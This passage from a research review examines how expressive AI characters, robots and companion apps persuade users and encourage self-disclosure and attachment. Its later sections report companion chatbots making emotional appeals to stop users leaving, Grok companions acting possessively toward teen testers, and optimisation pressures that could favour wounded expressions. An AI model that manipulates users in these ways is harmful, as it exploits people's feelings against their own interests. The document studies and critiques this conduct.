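Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit). One product in each pair had less packaging, so a participant could make from zero to four sustainable choices. Nobody bought or received anything. Participants also answered questions about environmental attitudes, scored from 1 to 7. The differences in the table are adjusted for starting scores and participants' characteristics, and an asterisk marks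 those that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| | Rise in sustainable choices | Choices, compared with no conversation | Choices, compared with chatbot | Attitudes, compared with no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | +0.49* | +0.51* | +0.36* |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61* | +0.60* | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48* | +0.50* | +0.14 |
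| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | +0.40* | +0.40* | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | | −0.05 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | | | |

The comparison between the unnamed woman and the chatbot is the fairest, since neither had a famous name or a moving story. With the woman, people made an average of 0.40 more sustainable choices each, or about two extra products for every five people. But the two conditions differed in voice, picture and spoken replies, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these mattered.

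Facial expression cannot be the reason, because the figures were still images, and the paper describes no lip movement or change of expression in any of them. The experiment may therefore mainly compare talking with typing. People speak faster than they type, so five minutes of speech probably covered more about packaging than five minutes of typing. The wording also differed. Prompts to reflect appeared in 84 percent of the chatbot's text segments and 72 percent of the woman's, according to a program that classified the agents' sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, but the paper does not name the language model behind the spoken ones.

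It is also odd that the chatbot affected choices no more than having no conversation at all. Typed conversations with AI can change people's minds, as an experiment on warm wording described below illustrates. The figures' advantage may therefore come partly from an unusually weak chatbot.

Trust does not explain the advantage, except partly for the whale. Participants rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7, but the woman changed more choices. The Thunberg figure had the largest effect on choices and was rated only slightly more credible, at 4.74. The whale scored 5.32, and credibility statistically accounted for about a quarter of the difference between its effect and the chatbot's. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have found the whale credible because it had already persuaded them.

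Only the whale raised attitudes compared with no conversation, although its effect was not significantly larger than the Thunberg figure's. The whale's story is a more likely reason than its picture, which was a still image like the others. The classifier found first-person testimony in 55 percent of the whale's text segments and in no more than 23 percent of any other system's. In their written comments, 22 of the 97 people who talked to the whale mentioned affected animals, ecosystems or the animal's point of view, while only one person in any other group did.

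None of the figures significantly increased support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information or the portion of a study bonus that people pledged to a climate cause. The only effect on behavior was on a free choice about packaging, the topic of the conversation people had just had.

About two months later, 287 participants returned and repeated the product task before talking to their assigned system again. Those in the whale group made, on average, 0.66 more sustainable choices than those who had never had a conversation. The other figures' advantages over that group, between 0.26 and 0.45, were not statistically significant, but neither were the differences between the whale and the other figures. Participants could also repeat their assigned conversation between the two waves, so the results do not show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. The margin of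 error for the unnamed woman runs from −0.24 to 0.76, so her effect may have disappeared or grown.

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, recorded a real choice rather than the choice of a product picture, which has no consequences for the person choosing. Forty people put on a headset and talked about health with an animated coach in a virtual living room, and 20 typed to a text-only coach with the same instructions. The animated coach moved its lips roughly in time with its speech, followed the person with its eyes and swayed slightly, but showed no emotion. Afterwards, the researchers offered each person a snack, apparently as thanks, and noted whether they took a healthy one.

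People who met the animated coach had a stronger sense of being in the same place as the coach (3.49 against 2.58 out of 5) and more social presence (3.16 against 2.81). For snack choice, Lim and colleagues report only whether it depended on the genders of the person and the animated coach. People tended to choose healthier snacks after meeting a coach of the opposite gender. Lim and colleagues give two p values for this pattern, .048 and .064, and describe it as not statistically significant.

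That comparison cannot show whether the animated coach did better than text. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, who cite the 2025 journal version, report that the study found embodiment increased presence but had no reliable effect on healthy snack choice. With groups of 40 and 20, the study could easily have missed such an effect. If half the people with the text coach had chosen a healthy snack, about 85 percent of the others would have needed to choose one for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

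Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also mention a 2026 study by Albrecht and colleagues, in which people talked to an AI version of their future self through text, a voice or an animated figure. All three had similar main effects. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn add that reviews of embodied agents show no general advantage to having a body across tasks. An average over such studies would be hard to interpret, because adding a body has meant a still picture in one experiment and a headset, a room and a moving figure in another.

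### An AI presenter compared with a person

Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, compared a video of a man with a video of a lifelike AI-generated copy of him, which they call a digital avatar. Both delivered the same message encouraging viewers to be screened for pancreatic cancer. Some viewers saw a doctor in a white coat and others a blogger in casual clothes. The researchers told everyone that the human speaker had written the message.

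The analysis covers 211 viewers in China. Those who saw the man himself reported a stronger intention to get screened than those who saw his replica (5.80 against 5.44 out of 7), a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect. Viewers also considered the replica less responsible for the accuracy and consequences of the message, especially when it appeared as a doctor. Perceived responsibility statistically accounted for most of the difference in intentions.

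Wang and colleagues also found that perceived warmth explained part of the difference, but naturalness, trustworthiness and expertise did not explain a significant part of it. This suggests that viewers were not simply reacting to poor animation. If responsibility is the main reason, making the face more expressive would not remove the difference, because even a perfect replica cannot be held responsible for a mistake. But viewers rated responsibility and reported their intentions in the same questionnaire, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that varies responsibility directly.

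The comparison also has a serious flaw, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only the replica's videos carried the notice that Chinese rules require on AI-generated content. The notice alone could have lowered intentions, even if viewers would otherwise have responded equally well to both faces. The researchers also excluded people who misidentified the speaker, so the result applies only to viewers who knew whether they were watching AI.

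Results in other fields differ. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which virtual influencers sold products better than human ones, and an AI voice made climate change seem riskier because the voice sounded frightening. In other studies they cite, human audiobook narrators were more persuasive than AI ones, and in training, synthetic presenters were about as effective as human ones. Audiences may care more about who is responsible for advice about cancer than for advice about a purchase. The studies also differ in medium and design, so the subject is only one possible reason their results disagree.

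### A changing face and a donation

*The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* (Takagi and Terada, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about facial expression. Participants in Japan imagined receiving an unexpected gift of 1,000 yen and decided how much to donate to children orphaned by traffic accidents. They set the amount with a slider beneath a large-eyed cartoon girl. For half of them, her face changed as they moved the slider, from sad at zero through neutral at 500 yen to happy at 1,000. The others saw a neutral face throughout.

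The 98 people in the analysis donated an average of 456 yen with the changing face and 313 yen with the neutral one (p = .019), though no real money was involved. The difference is 46 percent, or about half a standard deviation. The estimate is imprecise, since the published averages and spreads are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 25 to 260 yen.

The experiment uses the method from Terada and Takeuchi's study of a line-drawn mouth, in which some people may have moved the slider until the face looked neutral. That explanation fits this experiment less well, because donations would have clustered around 500 yen if most people had stopped near the neutral face. The standard deviation was 320 yen, slightly more than if donations had been spread evenly from 0 to the maximum of 1,000 yen.

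The changing face expressed emotion, but it also reacted to each amount before the person committed to it, so anyone who considered giving nothing saw the girl become sad. People may have donated more to avoid upsetting her or because her reaction reminded them of the children. They may also have inferred from her reactions what she considered a good donation, through the reverse appraisal described in the previous section. To separate expression from responsiveness, researchers could add a face that changes at unrelated moments and a slider that responds with a color instead of a face.

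Takagi and Terada also mention a study by Wills and colleagues in which a robot with a human-like head collected real money at a charity event. It raised more when it responded to the people around it. This fits the idea that responsiveness matters, although the robot was physically present and the donors could see one another.

Blinking had no significant effect on donations (p = .59). In the versions with blinking, the girl blinked about three times a minute when happy and 24 times when sad, because earlier research had linked frequent blinking to negative emotions. People may not have noticed the difference or connected it with emotion. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect of nearly 0.6 standard deviations, so blinking may still have a smaller effect.

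The changing face also made no significant difference to how likable, intelligent or lifelike people found the girl, so it seems to have increased donations without improving their opinion of her. People who found her more lifelike did donate more, by about 161 yen per point on a five-point scale, but this cannot explain the changing face's effect, because it did not make her seem significantly more lifelike.

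A picture of eyes alone may also affect generosity, but the evidence is inconsistent. Takagi and Terada describe a well-known experiment in which such a picture increased donations, and a meta-analysis by Nettle and colleagues that found conflicting results for the average amount donated. Experiments on expression therefore need to compare an expressive face with a neutral one, as Takagi and Terada's did, rather than with an empty screen.

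### A robot that responds to the user's emotions

*The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025) tested emotional responses in a conversation, using NAO, a small humanoid robot that spoke, unlike the anime girl. NAO interviewed university students for 15 to 20 minutes about studying, sleep and coffee. It advised them to sleep seven to nine hours a night and to drink no more than two to four cups of coffee a day.

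In the emotional version, software transcribed each answer, translated it into English and looked for emotion in the words. NAO then used one of eight prepared versions of its next line, chosen to suit that emotion, and changed its eye color, for example to blue for sadness or yellow for joy. The neutral robot followed a plain script with its eye lights off. NAO cannot move its face, so the experiment tests emotional wording and colored lights, not facial expression.

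Students who talked to the emotional robot rated it as more emotionally responsive and scored it higher on a combined scale of understanding and trust (19.36 against 15.53). They also credited it with more thoughts and feelings. But their opinions about sleep and coffee did not change more overall. The paper reports a significant rise in agreement with one of six statements, that moderate caffeine can help performance, from 2.9 to 3.6 out of 7, but the p value it gives is .158, which is not significant at the usual .05 threshold.

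The researchers offered everyone a drink afterwards. About 54 percent of the students with the emotional robot chose one with caffeine, compared with 27 percent of the others, but this difference was not significant either. The robot had approved of moderate coffee drinking, so choosing coffee did not necessarily mean ignoring its advice. When asked, eight of the 27 students with the emotional robot said they would change how they studied, compared with none of the 15 with the neutral robot. The emotional robot may have influenced them, but Buracchio and colleagues did not check whether anyone changed their habits.

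The study is also too small to rule out a useful effect. The main analysis compares 19 students with 15, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about one standard deviation. Of the 27 interviews with the emotional robot, the researchers excluded five for technical faults and three because NAO's emotions did not match the student's closely enough. Students who express themselves clearly are easier to match and may also respond more warmly to a robot, so excluding the poor matches could have raised the ratings among those who remained.

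The emotional version also changed some of what NAO said. In one line, NAO called the idea of consuming caffeine "really disgusting", which expresses an opinion about coffee as well as an emotion. Researchers who want to test emotion alone have to keep such opinions the same in both versions.

### Virtual animals that want something

In a 2024 study by Harada and Sumi, described in *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (Sumi and Osawa, 2026), a virtual dog tried to get people to throw away some trash. People were more willing to pick up the trash when the dog looked sad or confused, often because they thought it needed help. When it looked happy, they tended to think it wanted to play, and when it looked angry, some found it frightening.

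As in the negotiations, people inferred a goal from the emotion, but the goal they inferred from the happy dog was unrelated to trash. A friendly expression is therefore not always the most persuasive. A sad expression is also a request for help, and whether a company should use one for its own benefit belongs in the discussion of manipulation.

Sumi and Osawa tested whether the effect extends beyond dogs. Sixteen students wore headsets that showed a virtual dog, cat or horse on the floor of the real room. In the full versions, the animal caught the student's attention, walked towards an object such as the trash, looked from the trash to the trash can and appeared to be in need. Some animals moved in ways typical of their species, while others all moved in the same way. In the simplest version, a dog only barked.

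In several tasks, students understood the barking dog less well and were less likely to respond as intended. Movements typical of the species made no consistent difference. These results favor clear signals over realistic animal behavior. They do not show that emotion was the cause, because the barking dog also did not walk to the trash or look at the trash can. A calm dog that did both might have worked just as well.

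The students also went through seven versions of the experiment and could guess what the researchers wanted. Once a student understood that the dog wanted the trash thrown away, the next animal hardly needed to persuade that student. Sumi and Osawa varied the order to spread this effect across the versions, but the students were still repeating a task rather than making a new decision each time.

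### Warm words without a face

Many virtual humans look friendly and say friendly things, and an experiment with text alone can show what the words contribute. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a new flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and said how confident they were in the experts' evaluation.

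They then chatted with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. The warm version of the assistant added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis, while the neutral version did not. The researchers also varied whether the assistant explained its points with examples from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided again. Yazan and colleagues counted a change in confidence as persuasion and a change in the decision as reliance on the AI.

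The neutral assistant that used no personal examples was the most persuasive. Adding warmth or personal examples alone made the assistant less persuasive. Adding both restored its persuasiveness but did not raise it above the neutral assistant's. The researchers detected no difference in reliance between the versions. In every version, most of the people who had approved the budget changed their decision after the chat.

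People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded and to rely on it, but neither warmth nor personal examples affected persuasion or reliance through trust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more. Researchers would therefore have missed how strongly the assistant influenced decisions if they had only surveyed trust, and the effect of warmth on confidence if they had only studied decisions.

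The result does not show that friendliness always backfires. Yazan and colleagues tested a rather superficial kind, and its praise and emojis may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risks, as a smile did after the imaginary moon crash in Torre's study. Arjmand's sympathetic robot, by contrast, responded to something people had told it about their pain. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer in Harborview, so changing one's mind was not a mistake. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some people might have changed their decision anyway.

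### What the face itself contributes

None of these experiments shows that a more expressive face makes a talking character's advice more persuasive. The whale and the other figures in that study had still faces, Lim's coach showed no emotion, and NAO could not move its face. Torre and colleagues did vary a talking character's expression, but this had no overall effect on how much advice people took. Takagi and Terada got the clearest positive result, with a silent anime girl who reacted to each possible donation.

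This pattern suggests that an expression is most persuasive when people have no other way of knowing what a character wants. Harada and Sumi's dog and the line-drawn face that raised offers in the ultimatum game could not speak either. The smile on Torre's character mattered only when he was silent, and then it backfired. Typed statements of emotion worked about as well as faces in de Melo's experiments, so a virtual human that can say it is pleased may gain little by also showing it.

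The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the silent characters differed from the talking ones in other ways. Most of the silent characters reacted to something the participant was doing at that moment, whereas Torre's character smiled while giving a prepared speech. A face that reacts to what the user says might be persuasive even when the character also speaks. Current systems can produce such reactions, so this could be tested.

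Researchers could give everyone the same advice, with half the participants hearing it and half reading it silently. Each participant would see a neutral face, a face that reacts to them or a face that shows the same expressions at unrelated moments. If the hypothesis is right, the reacting face should make more difference to those who read. The outcome should be an action that involves some sacrifice, such as donating their own money. To have a good chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of the six groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each, or about 2,300 in all.

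## Engagement, self-disclosure and attachment over repeated use

Most of the persuasion experiments ended after one conversation, but companies that sell virtual companions need users to come back, because their income usually comes from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. One pleasant exchange could become a habit if the character's expressive responses make the user feel connected to it, that connection makes it easier to say something personal, and having confided in the character gives the user a reason to return.

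Researchers have tested these links separately, some more thoroughly than others. The experiments on nods, mimicry and smiles gave mixed evidence that expressive displays create a connection. In Sue Lim's small study of health coaches, people looked more at the expressive coach through all six sessions but reported no more rapport with her. Several experiments have examined what makes people confide in a character, but the evidence on return visits comes mostly from interviews, surveys and users' reactions when a company changed its product.

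### Confiding in a virtual interviewer

SimSensei is a virtual woman on a screen who interviews people about their mental health. Researchers at the University of Southern California designed her for people who are reluctant to seek ordinary care. She begins with easy questions, such as where the person comes from, then asks about symptoms, such as poor sleep, and ends with something positive, such as what the person is most proud of. She can also ask a follow-up question, nod, change her expression or say "I'm sorry to hear that". In an early version, hidden operators chose and timed these responses, and the developers used the operators' choices to train a fully automatic version.

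Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, used automatic and human-operated versions of a virtual interviewer to test whether people feel freer to talk when they think nobody is listening. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room was operating her and could see and hear them. In each group, some participants got the automatic version and others got the operated one.

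People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a human controlled the interviewer (16.54 points against 18.61), and made less effort to give a good impression (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a human or a computer actually controlled the interviewer made no significant difference to either score. One participant who knew people were observing complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

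The paper gives the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, which is close to the effect on impression management. The groups were also no longer fully random, because only 145 of the 239 recruits remained, partly after the researchers excluded everyone who misidentified who had controlled the interviewer. People who met the clumsier automatic version may have found it hard to believe that a person was controlling it.

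These scores come from questionnaires, and Gratch and colleagues point out that they did not measure disclosure itself. USC Today's account of the later journal version goes further, reporting that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human observer was involved.

SimSensei looked and behaved the same way whatever people believed about it, so the experiment tests the effect of their beliefs rather than the effect of the character's appearance or behavior. The result gives designers a reason to tell users clearly that a character is software. But a conversation isn't necessarily private just because no person is listening, since a company may store it and staff may read it later.

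Studies of Timothy Bickmore's relational agents come closer to testing the effect of emotional display. Bickmore and colleagues built these agents to form a working relationship with users, for example while helping them change their health habits. The agents nod and use facial expressions, but they also make small talk, express empathy and tell the user things about themselves. Gratch and colleagues report that such techniques have increased rapport, trust and self-disclosure compared with agents that lack them. However, the agents use these techniques together, and the small talk may have a larger effect than the facial expressions.

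Over repeated meetings, a virtual human may lose some of its advantage as a listener. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which patients who kept talking to a virtual human became more inclined to present themselves favorably, while patients using a text system became less inclined to. In a 2025 study by Zhu and Broadbent, mostly with students, human-like agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information.

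Both findings make sense if people respond to software with a face somewhat as they would to another person. People talk more in company, but they also care more about what others think of them. Users who form a relationship with a virtual character might therefore tell it more about their lives but less about what they are ashamed of. This is a guess based on two studies, but it matters for clinics because the embarrassing answers are the ones they need most.

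### Talking to a face or typing to a chatbot

In *Talking Surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2025) asked 80 people in the United Kingdom to complete two psychological questionnaires. An AI interviewer asked follow-up questions about their answers. Some participants spoke to a photorealistic video character, whose appearance they picked from six options, and others typed to a chatbot. They gave 2,265 responses, about 28 each.

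People who spoke to the character gave more detailed and informative answers and engaged more relative to the time they spent, but they were not significantly more satisfied. In their comments, they mentioned delays between turns and unease at the nearly human face, and some preferred typing or talking.

As in the packaging experiment with the beluga whale, the face and the means of answering changed together, so the voice alone could explain why people gave longer answers in less time. A version with the voice but no face would show whether the face had any effect. Giving detailed answers to a survey is also very different from telling a character something painful.

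In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent to support distressed young people and examined how giving it a body and a structured method of therapy changed opinions of it. For safety, ten psychology practitioners played the part of the young people, and a human mediator could edit the agent's replies before it delivered them. Practitioners can judge whether a reply is sound, but their behavior cannot show whether a lonely student would confide in the agent or come back the next day.

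In preparatory sessions, four psychologists checked an earlier system's suggested replies to an actor playing a stressed student. They often approved replies to calm or moderately stressed messages unchanged, but frequently rewrote replies to highly stressed messages because they found the suggested wording vague, short on empathy or robotic. A more expressive face would not have fixed the wording, and it might have made the replies seem more sincere than was warranted.

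### Attachment and well-being

Hamada and Gu describe interviews with 18 people who had become friends with a character on Replika, a companion app. They started using the app out of curiosity, and the friendship grew as they came to trust the character and told it more about themselves. Their accounts suggest how disclosure can lead to repeated use, but the interviews excluded people who confided in Replika once, felt foolish and deleted the app.

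Users' reactions to losing a familiar companion are better evidence of real attachment. Hamada and Gu cite research on two product changes, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and the arrival of GPT-5, a new model for ChatGPT. The researchers analyzed 54,861 posts and surveyed 1,452 people. After the changes, negative reactions increased, more people described the change as a loss, and more demanded the old version back. Since ChatGPT users reacted this way too, strong attachment apparently does not require an animated face. A face may still strengthen attachment, but Hamada and Gu note that these studies did not isolate the effect of a visible body.

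Voice is another way to make a chatbot more human. Hamada and Gu also cite a four-week randomized trial in which people used either text or one of two voice modes. The mode made no significant difference to how lonely they felt or how much they socialized with other people.

Attachment can help or harm a user, possibly depending on who the user is. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people design chatbot characters and talk to them. Just under 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Of the users surveyed, 244 donated chat sessions, and more than 80 percent of those sessions revolved around emotional or social support. A company that only asks people why they use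 its product could therefore badly underestimate how many have come to rely on it.

Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had turned to a chatbot for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their chatbot also tended to have lower well-being, but intense users who found using the chatbot meaningful or took pride in it had high well-being scores.

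The Stanford findings are correlations, so they don't show that companions worsen loneliness, although the headline on the Stanford page suggests it. People who are already unhappy may confide more because they have more to confide, and people may turn to a chatbot because they have few friends. Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao, who ran the study, suspect a vicious circle in which chatbot use further reduces contact with other people. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some of them to use the service less.

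SimSensei was meant to elicit disclosures that a clinician could act on. What users tell a companion app may lead to no useful action, so more self-disclosure does not by itself show that anyone benefited.

Linthicum and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Companions*, a Stanford report from September, that the net effect of AI companions is still an open empirical question. The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organized with Anthropic and that staff from several other AI companies attended. The possible benefits it lists are less loneliness, practice at social skills, room to explore one's identity and support for people with no other options. Linthicum and colleagues argue that the design features that may bring these benefits can also lead to dependence, isolation and manipulation.

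The participants also disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. They came closer to agreeing that companions should help people practice for human relationships rather than replace them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of disengaging among the risky design features, but finds little scientific evidence so far that such features cause emotional harm across the population.

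### Emotional appeals when the user says goodbye

The best causal evidence about keeping users concerns the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. Software can therefore often detect when its most engaged users want to leave.

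The researchers then had a language model play the user in 200 chats with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On average, 37.4 percent of replies from five of the apps contained an emotional appeal. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, made no such appeals. These percentages come from short scripted chats, and the average gives each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it.

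In one experiment, 1,161 people talked with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie replied neutrally or with one of five appeals from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they were to stop using it.

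| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral reply did. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14 times, which fits the number of messages sent. That ratio is high partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no messages. The most effective appeal made people stay about six times as long, increasing the time from about 15 seconds to just over 90.

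Much of this extra engagement was people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered an appeal, and in 75.4 percent of them the person said again that they were going, often politely. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the appeal offered to tell them one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other appeals. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained a significant part of the effect.

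The crudest appeals, the grabbed arm and the pleading, provoked the strongest backlash. People who read them were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The promise of one more thing held people longest without measurably increasing either intention, although readers recognized it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that monitored only complaints would miss its most effective tactic. However, these were stated intentions toward an imaginary company, and nobody tracked whether real users left.

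In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the one-more-thing appeal worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it evidently does not depend on a long acquaintance. Guilt might matter more to somebody who has talked to the same character every evening for a year, but that cannot be tested in an experiment with strangers.

This evidence is all about words. A virtual human could also look hurt when the user tries to leave, and the cartoon girl who became sad when people moved a slider towards zero suggests that such a face could work. The farewell experiments give some reason to doubt this, because pleading was among the least effective appeals and made people want to quit. Researchers could test it by keeping the goodbye neutral and varying only the face, which could be calm, sad at the farewell, or sad at some earlier moment. They should also record whether people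 return the next day, because staying in the app for another minute doesn't show that someone has formed a habit.

### Companions with animated faces

Ani is the best known of the companions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched for paying users of Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend* (Desmarais, 2025) describes Ani as a Japanese girlfriend who responds to explicit commands. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, Grok described the companions as 3D characters that "react with movements, expressions", and their designers meant them to change as a subscriber builds a relationship with them.

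Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how these companions behaved between November 2025 and January 2026. The organization, which reviews media for families, used test accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17. Users raised their relationship level by talking to a companion and doing things it "likes", and they unlocked new clothes for the character by keeping up a streak. The app sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. The companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. When a tester proposed talking all night, the companion agreed at once.

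Teenagers who gave their real age in the app could talk to only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even this character began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content, which a short safety test would have missed.

Levels, streaks and notifications would also work in a text-only app. The animated body gives the user something to look at and dress, which may make the rewards more attractive, but a product review cannot separate the body's effect from that of the other features. Common Sense Media concludes that the features create dependence, but its testers, who documented them carefully, did not measure dependence in users.

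Tavus sells video characters called PALs and promises that they express emotion, "reacting in real time just like a person would". It offers them to businesses and to individuals who want to connect with a friend. Tavus says a PAL remembers what it has learned about a person and keeps that memory across text chat, voice and face-to-face video. If the memory works as advertised, a user who switches to a rival product has to start again with a character that has no memory of them.

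A smaller iPhone app makes a companion from a single photograph. The App Store's *AI AVATAR* listing says that the character "expresses emotions to match your facial expressions", the kind of mimicry tested in earlier experiments. In the study by Numata and colleagues, an animated chick that returned people's smiles improved their mood. Advertisements show what companies think customers want, but they are not evidence of how well the software reads a face or how it affects the person over months.

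### How a target for session length could favor exploitative displays

A company might end up with a character that looks hurt at every goodbye although nobody there decided to exploit anyone. Suppose it tries several versions of a character and keeps the one with the longest average session. The length of a session, T, has two parts:

T = V + H,

where V is time the user is glad to have spent and H is time spent because leaving felt awkward or something unfinished held the user back. The company sees only T. If a better sense of humor adds half a minute to V and a wounded look adds a full minute to H, the company keeps the wounded look.

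Such differences are easy to detect. The most effective appeal in the farewell experiment added 82 seconds. If session lengths in an app have a standard deviation of 15 minutes (an invented but plausible figure), a comparison with about 1,900 users per version would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size. An app with a million users could run hundreds of such comparisons and keep every change that lengthened sessions. No one has to think of the wounded look, because a language model that chooses an expression for each reply will produce many variations.

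*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats badly chosen optimization targets as a possible cause of harm that researchers still have to test. The traits it examines include a companion's anxiety about being abandoned and its tendency to make people feel protective. A virtual human's pleading face could both express that anxiety and make users feel protective.

The audit of farewells only partly fits the argument. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, made no emotional appeals. But if pressure to keep users in the app longer were the main cause, apps that show advertisements should have made the most appeals. PolyBuzz and Talkie did, but Chai, which also shows advertisements, made the fewest of any app except Flourish. Six apps are too few to establish a pattern either way.

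Clingy farewells also have a simpler source in human writing. Language models learn from a great deal of romance and melodrama, and users wrote many of the characters on Character.ai. A model that plays a possessive boyfriend well will object to a goodbye, even if no company has measured how the objection affects session length.

A company could choose a longer-term target, such as the share of users who are still active after three months. Judging by what people said they would do, this would lead the company to drop the grabbed arm and the pleading, which made people want to quit. The company would probably keep the promise of one more thing, which held people longest without annoying them and which they barely noticed.

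Researchers could test the argument by using software to adjust the expressions of two versions of the same character. The software would adjust one version to lengthen sessions and the other to make users more likely to say, a day later, that their time was well spent. If the argument is right, the first version should come to look sad at goodbyes more often than the second, even though nobody programmed it to.

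## When an expressive display is manipulative

A company that keeps a wounded look because it lengthens sessions may never have meant to exploit anyone, and its users can see the look for themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether such influence is manipulation. Some think the person must be unaware of it, and others that it must distort the person's judgment. A third view is that influence is manipulative if whoever uses it does not care whether it gives the person good reasons. Five cases show where these accounts differ:

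- A character nods while a user describes a painful event, although the software has not processed the words.
- A virtual interviewer at a clinic looks warm and sympathetic, which helps a patient describe symptoms that a doctor can treat.
- A tutor looks pleased when a student solves a kind of problem she used to get wrong.
- A sales agent looks hurt when a customer hesitates over an extended warranty.
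- A companion looks sad when a user says at midnight that he is logging off.

### Influence the user does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion offers people arguments or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening and why they gave in. Manipulation affects people's decisions without their realizing how, so they cannot weigh the influence or guard against it.

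They illustrate this with a martini lover who ought not to drink. If friends set out martinis to tempt her and she gives in, they have not manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing. But if other friends try to keep her sober by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will come across them, they have manipulated her, even though she agrees that she should not drink. By this definition, hidden influence is manipulation even when it leads to a better decision.

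The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that it is hard to say what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulative, because few people know the psychology behind a gruesome picture on a cigarette pack. Susser and colleagues reply that the picture's influence isn't hidden if people know roughly why the picture is there. It would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

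The same reply applies to facial expressions. A customer does not need to know how software produces a hurt look, only that the seller is using it to get the sale. If she takes it for a spontaneous reaction, its influence is hidden. If she recognizes the sales technique and buys anyway, Susser and colleagues would say that she acted on a bad reason but was not manipulated. The same look could therefore manipulate one customer and not another. Partly for this reason, Susser and colleagues also describe manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

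Uber's messages to its drivers are a close parallel to the companion. When drivers tried to log off, the app urged them to keep working, for example by telling them that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative, because drivers could see what the company was doing and the messages were not closely targeted. They would worry if a company timed such messages to the days when a driver's bills were due. By the same reasoning, a companion probably manipulates a user if it looks sadder when the software detects loneliness, but it does not if it looks sad at every goodbye and the user understands why.

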